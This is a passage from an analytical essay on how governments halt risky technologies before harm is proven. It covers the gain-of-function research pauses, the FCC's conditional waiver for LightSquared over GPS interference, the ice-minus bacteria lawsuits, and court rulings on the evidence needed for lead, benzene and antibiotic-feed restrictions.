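The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy on gain-of-function studies, which officials expected to happen in 2015, according to Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now*. The government did not adopt one until December 2017. In the meantime, NIH commissioned a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits, and the resulting report ran to more than a thousand pages. Reliable figures on laboratory accidents were scarce, so the firm mostly estimated how much more dangerous a modified virus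 would be than its natural parent, and did not try to determine how likely a pandemic was. The biosecurity board then advised in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

The government could therefore end the pause only once officials had agreed on a written policy, whatever the study found, and it did not have to find that any experiment was safe. The advantage of this condition was that everyone could tell when it had been met. But it set no deadline, and researchers whose projects had not received an exemption waited more than three years.

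### A review panel with three cases

The 2017 framework allowed funding to resume if the riskiest proposals first went to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. The panel weighed each proposal's benefits against its dangers and asked whether a safer method would answer the same question. The framework did not cover vaccine development or the monitoring of wild viruses.

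By the early 2020s the panel had examined only three projects. It had cleared new flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, which the public learned from a journalist. Three reviews is very few for a country that funds so much research on infectious disease. Perhaps very few proposals qualified, since the framework covered only pathogens likely to cause a pandemic. Or the funding agencies, which chose what the panel saw, may have referred too few. Outsiders could not tell which was true, because NIH did not publish the cases it had considered and decided not to refer.

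The best-known dispute over such a decision concerns coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH helped fund through an American non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, and Fauci each told Congress that the experiments fell outside the definition used for the 2014 pause. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research, counters that some of the hybrid viruses later proved more harmful in mice. NIH has said that these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have been its source, and nobody has proved where that virus came from. The episode is poor evidence that the pause allowed research that caused a pandemic, but better evidence that officials and critics could apply the same definition to the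 same experiments and reach opposite conclusions.

The Biden administration tried to fix the referral problem in May 2024 with a policy that combined oversight of enhanced pathogens with oversight of research open to misuse. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long called for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus but complained that the public would still learn little about what the government reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had disagreed with him for a decade, also welcomed it, but said its success would depend on how health officials interpreted it. Universities had prepared to follow the policy from May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an order to replace it.

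### The order of May 2025

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed agencies to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China, other "countries of concern", and countries with inadequate oversight. Elsewhere, agencies were to suspend funding at least until a new policy was ready, which was due within 120 days. The order cited the potential for widespread deaths and asserted that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices", which assumes an answer to the open question of where the virus came from.

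Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for the gain-of-function research it covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On June 18, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that terminations and suspensions would begin at once and gave every grant holder until June 30 to check its own projects for more of this research. The order had allowed for exceptions, which agencies were to report to the White House, but NIH announced that it would not accept requests for any.

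By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and a letter from its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 for possible suspension. In its *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025), the campaign group Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. Twelve of these fell under the order's clause on drug resistance. The group argued that most of the suspended studies looked for the genes that already let the bacterium survive treatment, and that some aimed to weaken it.

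Treatment Action Group cites the Washington Post's report that Memoli overruled NIH experts and added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had considered safe. NIH's version, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, is that staff were asked to list every project that could meet the definition and "inappropriately" removed those they judged did not. In both accounts, specialists had sorted the projects by danger, and a senior official discarded their sorting because he thought the order required pausing everything that might qualify.

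### Where the replacement stands

The White House approved the new policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. It names mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms that scientists warned about in 2024, as an example of what it forbids. Research that might meet the policy's definition can be funded after an independent review body has checked that it will not. Unlike the 2017 panel, which could approve making a more dangerous virus if the benefits were large enough, the new body is meant to ensure that nobody makes one. A footnote still asks officials to weigh the value of vaccines and treatments against the possible damage, but they do so earlier and less visibly, when they apply the definition.

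The pause has therefore become a permanent ban for some research and a permanent review requirement for the rest. When the pause ends for a given project depends on when agencies finish preparing. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, kept every flagged project paused until NIH had issued its instructions and the review body existed. The policy set deadlines of October 18 for the review body (90 days) and November 17 for the instructions (120 days), but another passage gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH does not appear to have published its instructions by early December 2026, so the suspension is probably still in force, 19 months after the order.

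### What a grant condition can and cannot reach

These halts worked through funding, which explains both their speed and their gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that controls who may hold certain listed germs and toxins. If the White House had needed such a law in 2014 or 2025, the work would probably have continued while the government waited for one. It could act within days because a funder can decline to pay for something without first proving that it is dangerous.

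Under the 2026 policy, an institution that breaks the rules may immediately lose its current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. For a university that depends on NIH grants, this is a stronger threat than most fines. Grant holders must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier for the government to sue over false statements.

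The policy only encourages companies that take no federal money to adopt similar checks, though failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later. An institution with federal life-science grants must report its privately funded gain-of-function research every year, but this requirement does not stop the research, and the government concedes in a footnote that ending all such research would take a new statute. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on privately funded research, and for draft legislation to fill any gaps, within 180 days. In July 2026 the new policy still left the question to a working group. A related rule on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same gap, because it covers only federal grantees. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues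 that Congress could close this gap with a text that already exists.

Foreign research is even harder to control through funding. Fouchier's return to work in 2013 showed that a laboratory with a second funder can carry on. The 2025 order went further than earlier rules by cutting off whole countries. This ends American support for work there, but it also ends NIH's only means of attaching conditions to that work. A Chinese laboratory that loses an American grant has no reason to keep sending NIH its safety reports. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how closely the laboratory followed the conditions, and the Wuhan dispute suggests that NIH did not always know.

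### Who decides what counts

Someone has to decide whether each project is covered, and the policy's wording leaves much to their judgment. The 2026 policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of one of the listed outcomes and sends research that "could potentially" produce one to the review body. Research meets the second standard when experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Whether a project is banned or reviewed may therefore depend on the difference between a substantial risk and a non-trivial one, and the policy puts no number on either. The other half of the test, significant negative consequences for society, is equally broad. It covers both a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses for an important farm commodity.

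Researchers must first state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition. Their institution must certify the answer, and the funder and the review body can then disagree with it. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist who wrongly answers no risks a five-year exclusion, while one who wrongly answers yes risks a delay for a review that should take about 90 days. Researchers therefore have an incentive to flag too much or avoid the topic. Under the 2017 framework the bias was probably toward flagging too little, because agencies that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it. Officials who have to decide which AI models an order covers face a similar problem.

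A narrower definition would not necessarily be better. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, which made it easy to apply but left out everything else, including germs not yet known to be dangerous. The later rules name outcomes instead, which covers new germs but also ordinary studies of drug resistance. The stated aim of the 2026 policy is to move from lists to judgements of risk. That makes the quality of the people judging more important, and in the summer of 2025 NIH's leadership had set aside the judgement of its own experts.

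### Critics on both sides

Advocates of stricter control have argued for years that the rules did not stop the most dangerous experiments, and the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) traces this complaint through the last three administrations. The advocates' best evidence is the three cases in the framework's early years. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya promised stronger oversight at his confirmation hearing, and NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the new policy as the first explicit prohibition.

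Microbiologists make the opposite complaint. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were slowing the development of treatments and diagnostic tests (*ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*, 2025). A year later it objected that the 2026 policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of forbidding the work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). His point is fair for tuberculosis research, because doctors already have to treat drug-resistant forms of the disease. It is weaker for experiments that could create a pandemic virus, because the accidents of 2014 happened at well-funded government laboratories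 with trained staff.

The reactions of Lipsitch and Gronvall, who fall between the two sides, are more telling. Both could accept the 2024 policy, but the 2026 policy that replaced it worries them. Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 order, but the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who applauded the 2024 policy, thinks its successor is meant to chill infectious disease research in general.

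### Whether the pauses prevented anything

No one can identify a pandemic that these pauses prevented. The concern behind them does have some basis. Lipsitch thinks a flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 probably came from a Soviet or Chinese laboratory, and many virologists agree that its close match to a strain from decades earlier is hard to explain otherwise. But no known outbreak has ever come from the kind of experiment the pauses covered, even in countries that did not take part.

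We can learn little from that clean record, because few laboratories have ever done this work. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If the 2014 pause prevented 30 laboratory-years of work, which is a guess, their figures imply that it removed between a 0.3 and a 3 percent chance of a pandemic. Since they thought such a pandemic could kill millions, that would be a large expected benefit, even though there would most likely have been no pandemic without the pause. Fouchier estimated, based on his own laboratory's safety measures, that a pandemic would be expected only once in billions of years. If he is right, the pause achieved almost nothing. Gryphon's study did not settle the disagreement because there was too little data on how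 often people in such laboratories make mistakes.

The calculation also depends on which projects a pause stops. Preventing thirty laboratory-years of work on transmissible bird flu might be very valuable. The same amount of work on how tuberculosis resists antibiotics is far less likely to start a pandemic, and it concerns a disease that kills more than a million people a year. NIH added projects to the 2025 suspension that its own staff had judged safe, which made the suspension larger without making it much more likely to prevent a disaster.

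## Permission that depends on passing a test

Under the gain-of-function rules of 2026, officials decide beforehand which experiments are too dangerous to fund. An authority can also approve a project on condition that someone tests and resolves a named risk. The developer may then build, hire and borrow straight away, but may not open for business until the authority accepts the results. A failed test therefore has the same effect as a refusal, but comes after the developer has spent the money. This happened to LightSquared, an American company that planned a nationwide wireless network.

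### A signal next to GPS

LightSquared and its predecessors had sold satellite phone and data services since 1996. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses most American users of the airwaves, allowed the business to supplement its satellites with ground towers that used the same frequencies. In March 2010 a hedge fund, Harbinger, took control and planned to make the towers the core of a mobile broadband network. The FCC approved the takeover on condition that the network cover at least 100 million people by the end of 2012 and 260 million by the end of 2015.

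LightSquared's frequencies were next to those of the Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground, so receivers have to be sensitive, and many also pick up neighbouring frequencies. This does little harm when only satellites use those frequencies, but a powerful tower nearby can drown out the GPS signal, which engineers call overload. Spillover, the more familiar problem, occurs when a transmitter leaks energy into someone else's band. According to Genachowski (2012), a set of letters to Congress from the FCC's chairman, the GPS industry had settled the spillover problem with LightSquared's predecessor in August 2009 and raised overload only in late 2010. Because overload depends partly on the receiver, LightSquared could stay within its own band and still jam GPS, so each side could blame the other's equipment.

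The objection arrived while LightSquared was asking the FCC for more freedom over which phones its wholesale customers could sell. FCC rules tied the company's towers closely to its satellite service. On January 26, 2011, the FCC granted a waiver of those rules with a condition about GPS. The danger came from the towers, whatever phones people carried, but the request gave the agency a convenient time to impose the condition.

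### The terms of the waiver

The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2011) required LightSquared to help organise a working group with the GPS industry. The group was to test many kinds of receiver, look for ways to prevent overload, and deliver a final report by June 15. The company could not start commercial service under the waiver until the FCC sent it a letter confirming that concerns about interference with GPS had been resolved. Before sending the letter, the FCC had to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that represents federal users of the airwaves.

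These terms made clear who would decide and that the network would stay off until they did. But nobody knew what result would count as a pass, because the FCC did not define "harmful interference". It also left the coverage deadlines in place, so LightSquared had to keep building a network it might never be allowed to switch on. The company had already spent $600 million on a new satellite and was paying another operator, Inmarsat, $337.5 million to rearrange the frequencies they shared.

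### Who ran the tests

The FCC said that LightSquared would choose the working group's participants, schedule its meetings and set its agenda, and that FCC staff would not supervise. LightSquared co-chaired the group with the main GPS trade body, according to the FCC's *Comment Deadlines Established Regarding the LightSquared Technical Working Group Report* (2011). Federal agencies ran separate tests at the same time.

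After the first round of tests, NTIA (2011) told the FCC in July 2011 that LightSquared's planned network posed "a significant potential for harmful interference" to GPS. LightSquared had by then offered to start with only the lower 10 megahertz of its band, the part farthest from GPS. It argued that this would solve the problem for all but high-precision receivers, such as those used in surveying and farming. A coalition of GPS companies disagreed. According to the trade magazine Twice, the coalition counted interference in 6 of 39 mobile phones and 20 of 29 navigation receivers.

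The FCC asked for another round of tests, limited to the lower 10 megahertz. NPEF, a federal engineering forum on satellite navigation led by the Defense and Transportation departments, ran most of them, and its *Follow-on Assessment of LightSquared Ancillary Terrestrial Component Effects on GPS Receivers* (2012) describes the method. Over four days that autumn, engineers tested receivers in a shielded chamber at White Sands, New Mexico. They played a simulated GPS signal, then added LightSquared's signal, using an antenna and filters the company supplied, and raised its power one decibel at a time. A model of how radio waves travel over terrain converted each power level into a distance from a tower.

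The engineers counted interference as harmful once it raised a receiver's noise by one decibel, or about a quarter. By that standard, at distances of more than 100 metres from a tower, the signal harmed 69 of 92 general navigation receivers (75 percent) and 83 percent of high-precision and timing receivers.

*FCC and NTIA Deliver Significant Double Blow to LightSquared* (Holmes, 2012) reported that LightSquared objected to the one-decibel standard and complained that the testers had used obsolete devices. The first objection has some merit, because the standard measures noise, and a slightly noisier receiver may still give the right position. At the highest power, the effects ranged from nothing significant to a complete loss of GPS. The sample also wasn't random, because agencies and manufacturers chose which receivers to have tested. The 75 percent therefore applies only to the devices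 tested, and the share among receivers in everyday use could have been higher or lower.

The engineers simulated only one tower, which favoured LightSquared because a city would have had many. Idaho National Laboratory observed the work and found no major discrepancies, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed the findings and agreed that the signal harmed most of the devices. The tests are good evidence that the network would have degraded many GPS receivers, but weaker evidence of how often a driver would have been sent the wrong way.

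### The FCC moves to withdraw permission

In January 2012 the deputy secretaries of defense and transportation wrote to NTIA on behalf of nine federal agencies, which had unanimously concluded that both LightSquared's original plan and its modified plan would cause harmful interference to many receivers (National Executive Committee for Space-Based PNT, *Letter to NTIA on LightSquared Testing*, 2012). The Federal Aviation Administration had separately found the plans incompatible with several aircraft safety systems. The nine agencies saw no reason for more testing.

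NTIA passed this on to the FCC on February 14. *Interference Studies Lead FCC to Block LightSquared Operations* (2012), a government account, quotes NTIA's conclusion that no remedy would both solve the problem and leave LightSquared with an adequate commercial network. Nobody had tested filters or upgraded receivers, because none were available for the second round. The engineering forum estimated that refitting military and aviation equipment would take at least 10 to 15 years.

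The FCC announced the same day that it would not lift its prohibition. The FCC's *Comment Sought on Letter from NTIA Regarding LightSquared Network* (2012), issued the next day, proposed to cancel the waiver and indefinitely suspend the 2004 permission for towers. A later FCC order still described the withdrawal as a proposal. The FCC did not need to complete it, because the network was already off by default. Congress had reinforced that default in December 2011 by forbidding the agency to spend money on lifting the condition until it had resolved the GPS concerns.

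LightSquared had meanwhile asked the FCC to rule that GPS receivers had no right to protection from a network that kept within its technical limits. Cybertelecom's *FCC Public Notice* (2012) reproduces the request. The FCC asked for comments, but the company filed for bankruptcy in May 2012, before it got a ruling.

This stop had better evidence behind it than most preemptive stops. Engineers measured the interference on real GPS receivers before any tower entered service, whereas the officials who stopped Libra had only analogies. The tests also prompted a redesign. By late 2012 LightSquared was asking to give up the channel closest to GPS, according to *Reference Documents*, a government chronology.

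### Ligado's unusable licence

The company left bankruptcy in December 2015 and renamed itself Ligado Networks. It settled with three of the GPS manufacturers that had opposed it, Deere, Garmin and Trimble, and proposed running its towers at much lower power. Federal agencies remained opposed even after more testing. The Transportation Department tested 80 receivers in 2016 and found high-precision models the most vulnerable, according to Inside GNSS's *ABC Assessment Data Shows Wide Impacts to Some GPS Receivers*. Inside GNSS's *Technical Panel* reported that a federal panel later compared five sets of tests and judged the existing results sufficient to decide the matter. The two sides still disagreed over what counted as failure; the agencies wanted to keep the one-decibel standard, and Ligado wanted to measure errors in position.

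In April 2020 the FCC unanimously approved Ligado's network. It rejected the one-decibel standard and limited the towers to about 10 watts, compared with roughly 1,600 watts in the 2011 tests. It also required Ligado to coordinate with federal agencies and repair or replace government receivers that its signals affected. The approval does not show that the 2012 decision was a mistake, because the FCC was judging a far weaker signal.

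The Defense Department argued that the network would still disrupt military GPS, and NTIA filed a *Petition for Reconsideration* with the FCC. In January 2021 Congress passed a defence law that, according to Taranto (2026) in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*, made Ligado's service "even more dependent on decisions by DoD". The law also ordered a review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Ligado (2021) told the reviewers that its stations put less energy into the GPS band than those of other nearby operators. This addressed the old complaint about spillover more than the one about overload.

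The Academies published their review in September 2022. The reviewers concluded that most ordinary navigation, mobile phone and certified aviation receivers would not suffer significant harm, but that some high-precision receivers would. They found that Iridium satellite terminals, which the military uses, would also be significantly harmed if they were close to Ligado's handsets. They doubted that replacing military receivers was practical, and thought that neither side's measure of interference was adequate alone. Ligado dropped a trial it had planned for that autumn in northern Virginia.

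In October 2023 Ligado sued the government for taking its property without payment, alleging that the Defense Department was using the licensed frequencies and that federal agencies had refused to cooperate with the steps the licence required. In March 2026 a federal appeals court let the case continue but sent the central question, whether an FCC licence is property that other agencies can take, back to the lower court. A 1940 Supreme Court ruling counts against Ligado because it held that a licence gives nobody "anything in the nature of a property right".

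Ligado has since raised its claim to $50 billion (Neenan 2026, *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department*). In October the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case (Neenan 2026, *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*). Ligado went bankrupt in January 2025 and now wants to transfer rights to AST SpaceMobile, which would use the band for 96 satellites. A court has ordered Inmarsat to support the FCC application (Bloomberg Law 2026, *Inmarsat Must Support Ligado L-Band FCC Bid, Third Circuit Rules*).

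### The ice-minus bacteria

LightSquared failed a test of whether its network would do harm. A project can also stop because officials did not properly examine whether it would do harm. This happened in recombinant DNA research, after NIH began to allow exceptions to its ban on releasing modified organisms.

*Pseudomonas syringae*, a common bacterium on leaves, has a protein that helps ice form, so crops carrying it freeze at slightly higher temperatures. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for the protein. They planned to spray a plot of potatoes with the altered "ice-minus" bacteria, which they hoped would crowd out the ordinary kind and protect the plants from frost. NIH approved the experiment in 1983. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued.

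Its case relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. An agency usually begins with an environmental assessment, a short document that must still examine the possible consequences, as Quimbee's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* explains. If the effects could be significant, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement. Guidance from the Council on Environmental Quality lists what the statement must cover, including alternatives to the project and any irreversible use of resources. But an agency that finds a serious harm may still go ahead, because the Act only requires it to study the effects before deciding.

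In May 1984 a federal judge blocked the Berkeley experiment. According to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), NIH had changed its rules to permit releases and then approved this one without the required study. The appeals court upheld the block in February 1985 but let NIH go on considering other releases. According to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the court ruled that NIH had not adequately assessed whether it needed an environmental impact statement. The judges were particularly troubled that NIH had hardly considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field.

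Neither court found that the bacteria were dangerous. The foundation only had to show that NIH had skipped a step, which is much easier than persuading a judge that a risk is real. NIH could also end the halt itself by doing the study.

### From the courtroom to the strawberry field

By then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also reviewing such tests, because bacteria that protect crops from frost count as a pesticide. In 1985 it gave a California company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, a permit to try a similar product on strawberries. The foundation sued again and lost. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) reports the March 1986 ruling that the permit complied with pesticide law. The second case shows that this kind of objection is much weaker once an agency has reviewed a test carefully.

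Later that month the EPA suspended the permit anyway, because a year earlier the company had injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland headquarters without permission to test them outdoors. The EPA fined the company and required more work before issuing a new permit. The strawberry trial took place in April 1987, and the Berkeley potato trial followed within days. Vandals damaged plants at both sites. The bacteria reduced frost damage, and monitors found little sign of them beyond the plots, but nobody ever sold the product.

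The trials suggest that the lawsuit delayed something harmless for about three years. They don't prove that the court was wrong, because the scientists used monitoring and buffer zones that the later reviews had examined in detail. The delay mostly produced better information about a question NIH had neglected.

Opponents of a technology now have less to gain from this kind of lawsuit. In a May 2025 ruling on a Utah railway, the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how much environmental study is enough, and said that a flawed study need not cancel an approval. The Act also applies only when a federal agency funds, permits or carries out a project, so if a company needs no federal money or permission, there is no federal decision for a court to block.

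### What made the conditions work or fail

Both cases suffered from the lack of a measurable criterion. The FCC started the LightSquared tests without one, and the one-decibel standard came from NTIA, which represented GPS users, so the company could plausibly call it unfair. The federal agencies did not offer to draft interference standards for future projects until January 2012, in the letter in which they declared LightSquared's plans unworkable. If the FCC had set a standard a year earlier, LightSquared might still have lost, but it could have redesigned its network or given up before spending so much. An AI developer whose release depended on safety evaluations would want to know the pass mark in advance for the same reason.

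The LightSquared tests had stronger checks than the biological case did at first. LightSquared and the GPS industry both wanted to control the result, so each had a reason to catch the other's mistakes, and outside laboratories checked the decisive round. In the biological case, NIH judged an experiment it was responsible for approving, and a private company decided for itself that its rooftop trees did not count as outdoors. Rival testers cannot settle every dispute, though. LightSquared and the agencies largely agreed about what happened to the receivers but disagreed over how much it mattered, which the final decision-maker has to judge.

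In 2011 the decision plainly belonged to the FCC, and the company knew what kind of letter it needed. After 2020 Ligado had the FCC's approval but still depended on the Defense Department, which did not have to decide by any date. Ligado could have challenged an outright refusal. Instead it received a licence it could not use and, so far, six years of argument about who was responsible.

What happened if officials did nothing mattered most. The drug law that Frances Kelsey worked with treated their silence as approval, while the LightSquared waiver kept the company from going ahead until they acted, so an unresolved doubt was enough to protect GPS. This gave the company a strong reason to finish the tests, but it also rewarded opponents for raising new objections. A deadline for objections would limit that tactic, but it could also exclude valid ones. The GPS industry raised overload more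 than a year after it had settled its earlier complaint, and the problem turned out to be real.

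## What courts accept as evidence of a harm that has not happened

LightSquared went bankrupt before any judge considered whether its network interfered with GPS badly enough to be kept off. When other companies have sued, courts have decided how much evidence officials need. A stop that loses in court rarely lasts, because the agency has to withdraw it or start again, so in practice officials have to meet the standard of evidence that judges enforce. Four decisions between 1976 and 2006, by two American courts, an EU court and a trade panel, set very different standards.

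### Lead in gasoline

American refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 because it let engines run more efficiently. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, or that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. The argument was over whether lead from cars was hurting anyone. People also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from.

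The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". The agency interpreted this to mean a significant risk of harm, and in 1973 it ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years. Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule 2–1, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule 5–4.

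In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, so the EPA did not have to wait for an injury. A hurricane, for example, endangers a town even if it misses. Wright contrasted this with another section of the Clean Air Act, which let the EPA set national air standards only for a pollutant that "has an adverse effect" on health. He thought it reasonable for that section to require actual harm because the standards forced every state to act.

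Ethyl argued that the harm must at least be probable. Wright answered that danger depends on both likelihood and severity, so a small risk of a great harm can count as a danger. He relied on a 1975 case about a mining company that was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. No one had proved that swallowing the fibres caused cancer, but the court ordered the dumping to end. Because the risk was fairly remote, the court gave the company a reasonable time to comply.

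Wright did not require "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" from an expert agency working at the limits of science under a precautionary law. The EPA could rely on trends, preliminary data and theoretical projections, though not on "hunches or wild guesses". He also explained why better proof was unavailable. Americans had lived with that much lead for only 15 to 20 years, and the damage might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone breathed the lead, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and researchers could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses to get an answer sooner. The first two obstacles would apply to any technology that spreads quickly to everyone.

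Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted the close vote and the judges' deep disagreement. Congress sided with the majority the next year, when it amended the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Americans' average blood lead then fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of paint and food cans, but the fall closely followed the decline in leaded gasoline. The EPA was therefore probably right that leaded gasoline raised blood lead, the point its opponents had contested hardest.

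### Benzene

Four years after Ethyl, the Supreme Court required more evidence. Benzene, a chemical in solvents and fuels, causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had limited it to 10 parts per million of workplace air since 1971. In 1977 OSHA issued an emergency rule cutting the limit to 1 part per million. An appeals court blocked the rule two days before it was due to take effect, then struck down OSHA's permanent 1978 version.

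OSHA had little evidence about workers exposed to 10 parts per million of benzene or less. A Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 such workers, when 0.2 would be expected by chance. But the three had probably worked with other carcinogens, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure. Another study, of two Ohio factories, seemed to show a danger below 15 parts per million, but inspectors' old records showed that levels at one factory had been well over 100.

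The agency relied on its policy for anything that causes cancer, rather than on these studies. Under that policy, it assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then set the lowest limit that companies could meet without ruin.

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that policy in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, said the law's promise of safe workplaces did not mean workplaces free of all risk, since people don't call driving unsafe even though it carries some risk. OSHA first had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not" to exist at 10 parts per million. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had given the agency too much of its own lawmaking power.

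Under this test, OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, not that any worker would probably die, and even a small risk could be significant. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapour might well qualify, while a one-in-a-billion chance from a drink of chlorinated water would not. He added that OSHA did not need scientific certainty. But because industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, he worried that a policy of presuming danger would give the agency almost unlimited power. In one branch of oil refining, the new limit would have cost $82,000 for each of the 300 workers it protected.

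In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which had disabled many textile workers, and ruled that the agency did not have to weigh costs against benefits once it had found a significant risk. Without that finding, even a unanimous medical warning may not justify a limit. According to a Justice Department brief, every expert OSHA consulted about cottonseed mills recommended medical checks for the workers, but in 1985 the agency found too little evidence of significant risk to set an exposure limit.

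OSHA adopted the benzene limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that exposures during the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. An industry witness had told OSHA that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years, or about three over nine years. Both estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate from workers who breathed far more benzene. But because OSHA had the burden of proof, workers bore the risk while the agency assembled its case.

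### A ban against the scientists' advice

For decades European farmers put low doses of antibiotics in animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, pass the resistance to people through food, and leave doctors with fewer effective drugs. In December 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made.

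The Council had little support from its own advisers. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, but acknowledged in its report that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use related drugs. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats with new evidence that resistance could pass between bacteria. The committee replied that the experiment added nothing new.

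Pfizer sued, as did Alpharma, which made another of the banned antibiotics. In 1999 the president of the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) refused to suspend the ban during the case, so the antibiotics stayed off the market for more than three years before the judgment. OSHA's emergency rule on benzene, by contrast, never took effect.

The court ruled for the Council in September 2002. According to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release, the judges held that officials may act before a risk is fully apparent, but may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" or aim for zero risk. Scientists must first assess the danger as thoroughly as time allows, and then politicians decide how much risk society should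 accept. Politicians may reject the scientists' advice, but only with reasons of comparable scientific quality.

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, approves of this division of labour because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks are acceptable. The judges applied their own conditions leniently. They required officials to consult an independent scientific committee except in exceptional circumstances, but excused the Council for relying on the rat study without a proper opinion on it. They also upheld the ban on Alpharma's product, bacitracin zinc, although nobody had asked the committee about it, because officials already knew enough about similar antibiotics. The judges seem to have given most weight to the fact that resistance is, in the court's words, "a virtually irreversible phenomenon".

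Later evidence supports part of the Council's reasoning. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues found in 2001 that virginiamycin resistance in one common gut bacterium from Danish chickens had halved within three years of Denmark's ban. This makes it likely that the drug in the feed was causing resistance in the animals, but it does not show how many people would have fallen ill.

Opponents of a product can also use the precautionary principle in court. In 2007, after Sweden sued, the same court cancelled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, because solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts about a chemical's safety can justify refusing it. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* follows this line of cases, in which the principle is a "sword" used against regulators rather than a "shield" used by them.

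### Europe's halt on modified crops

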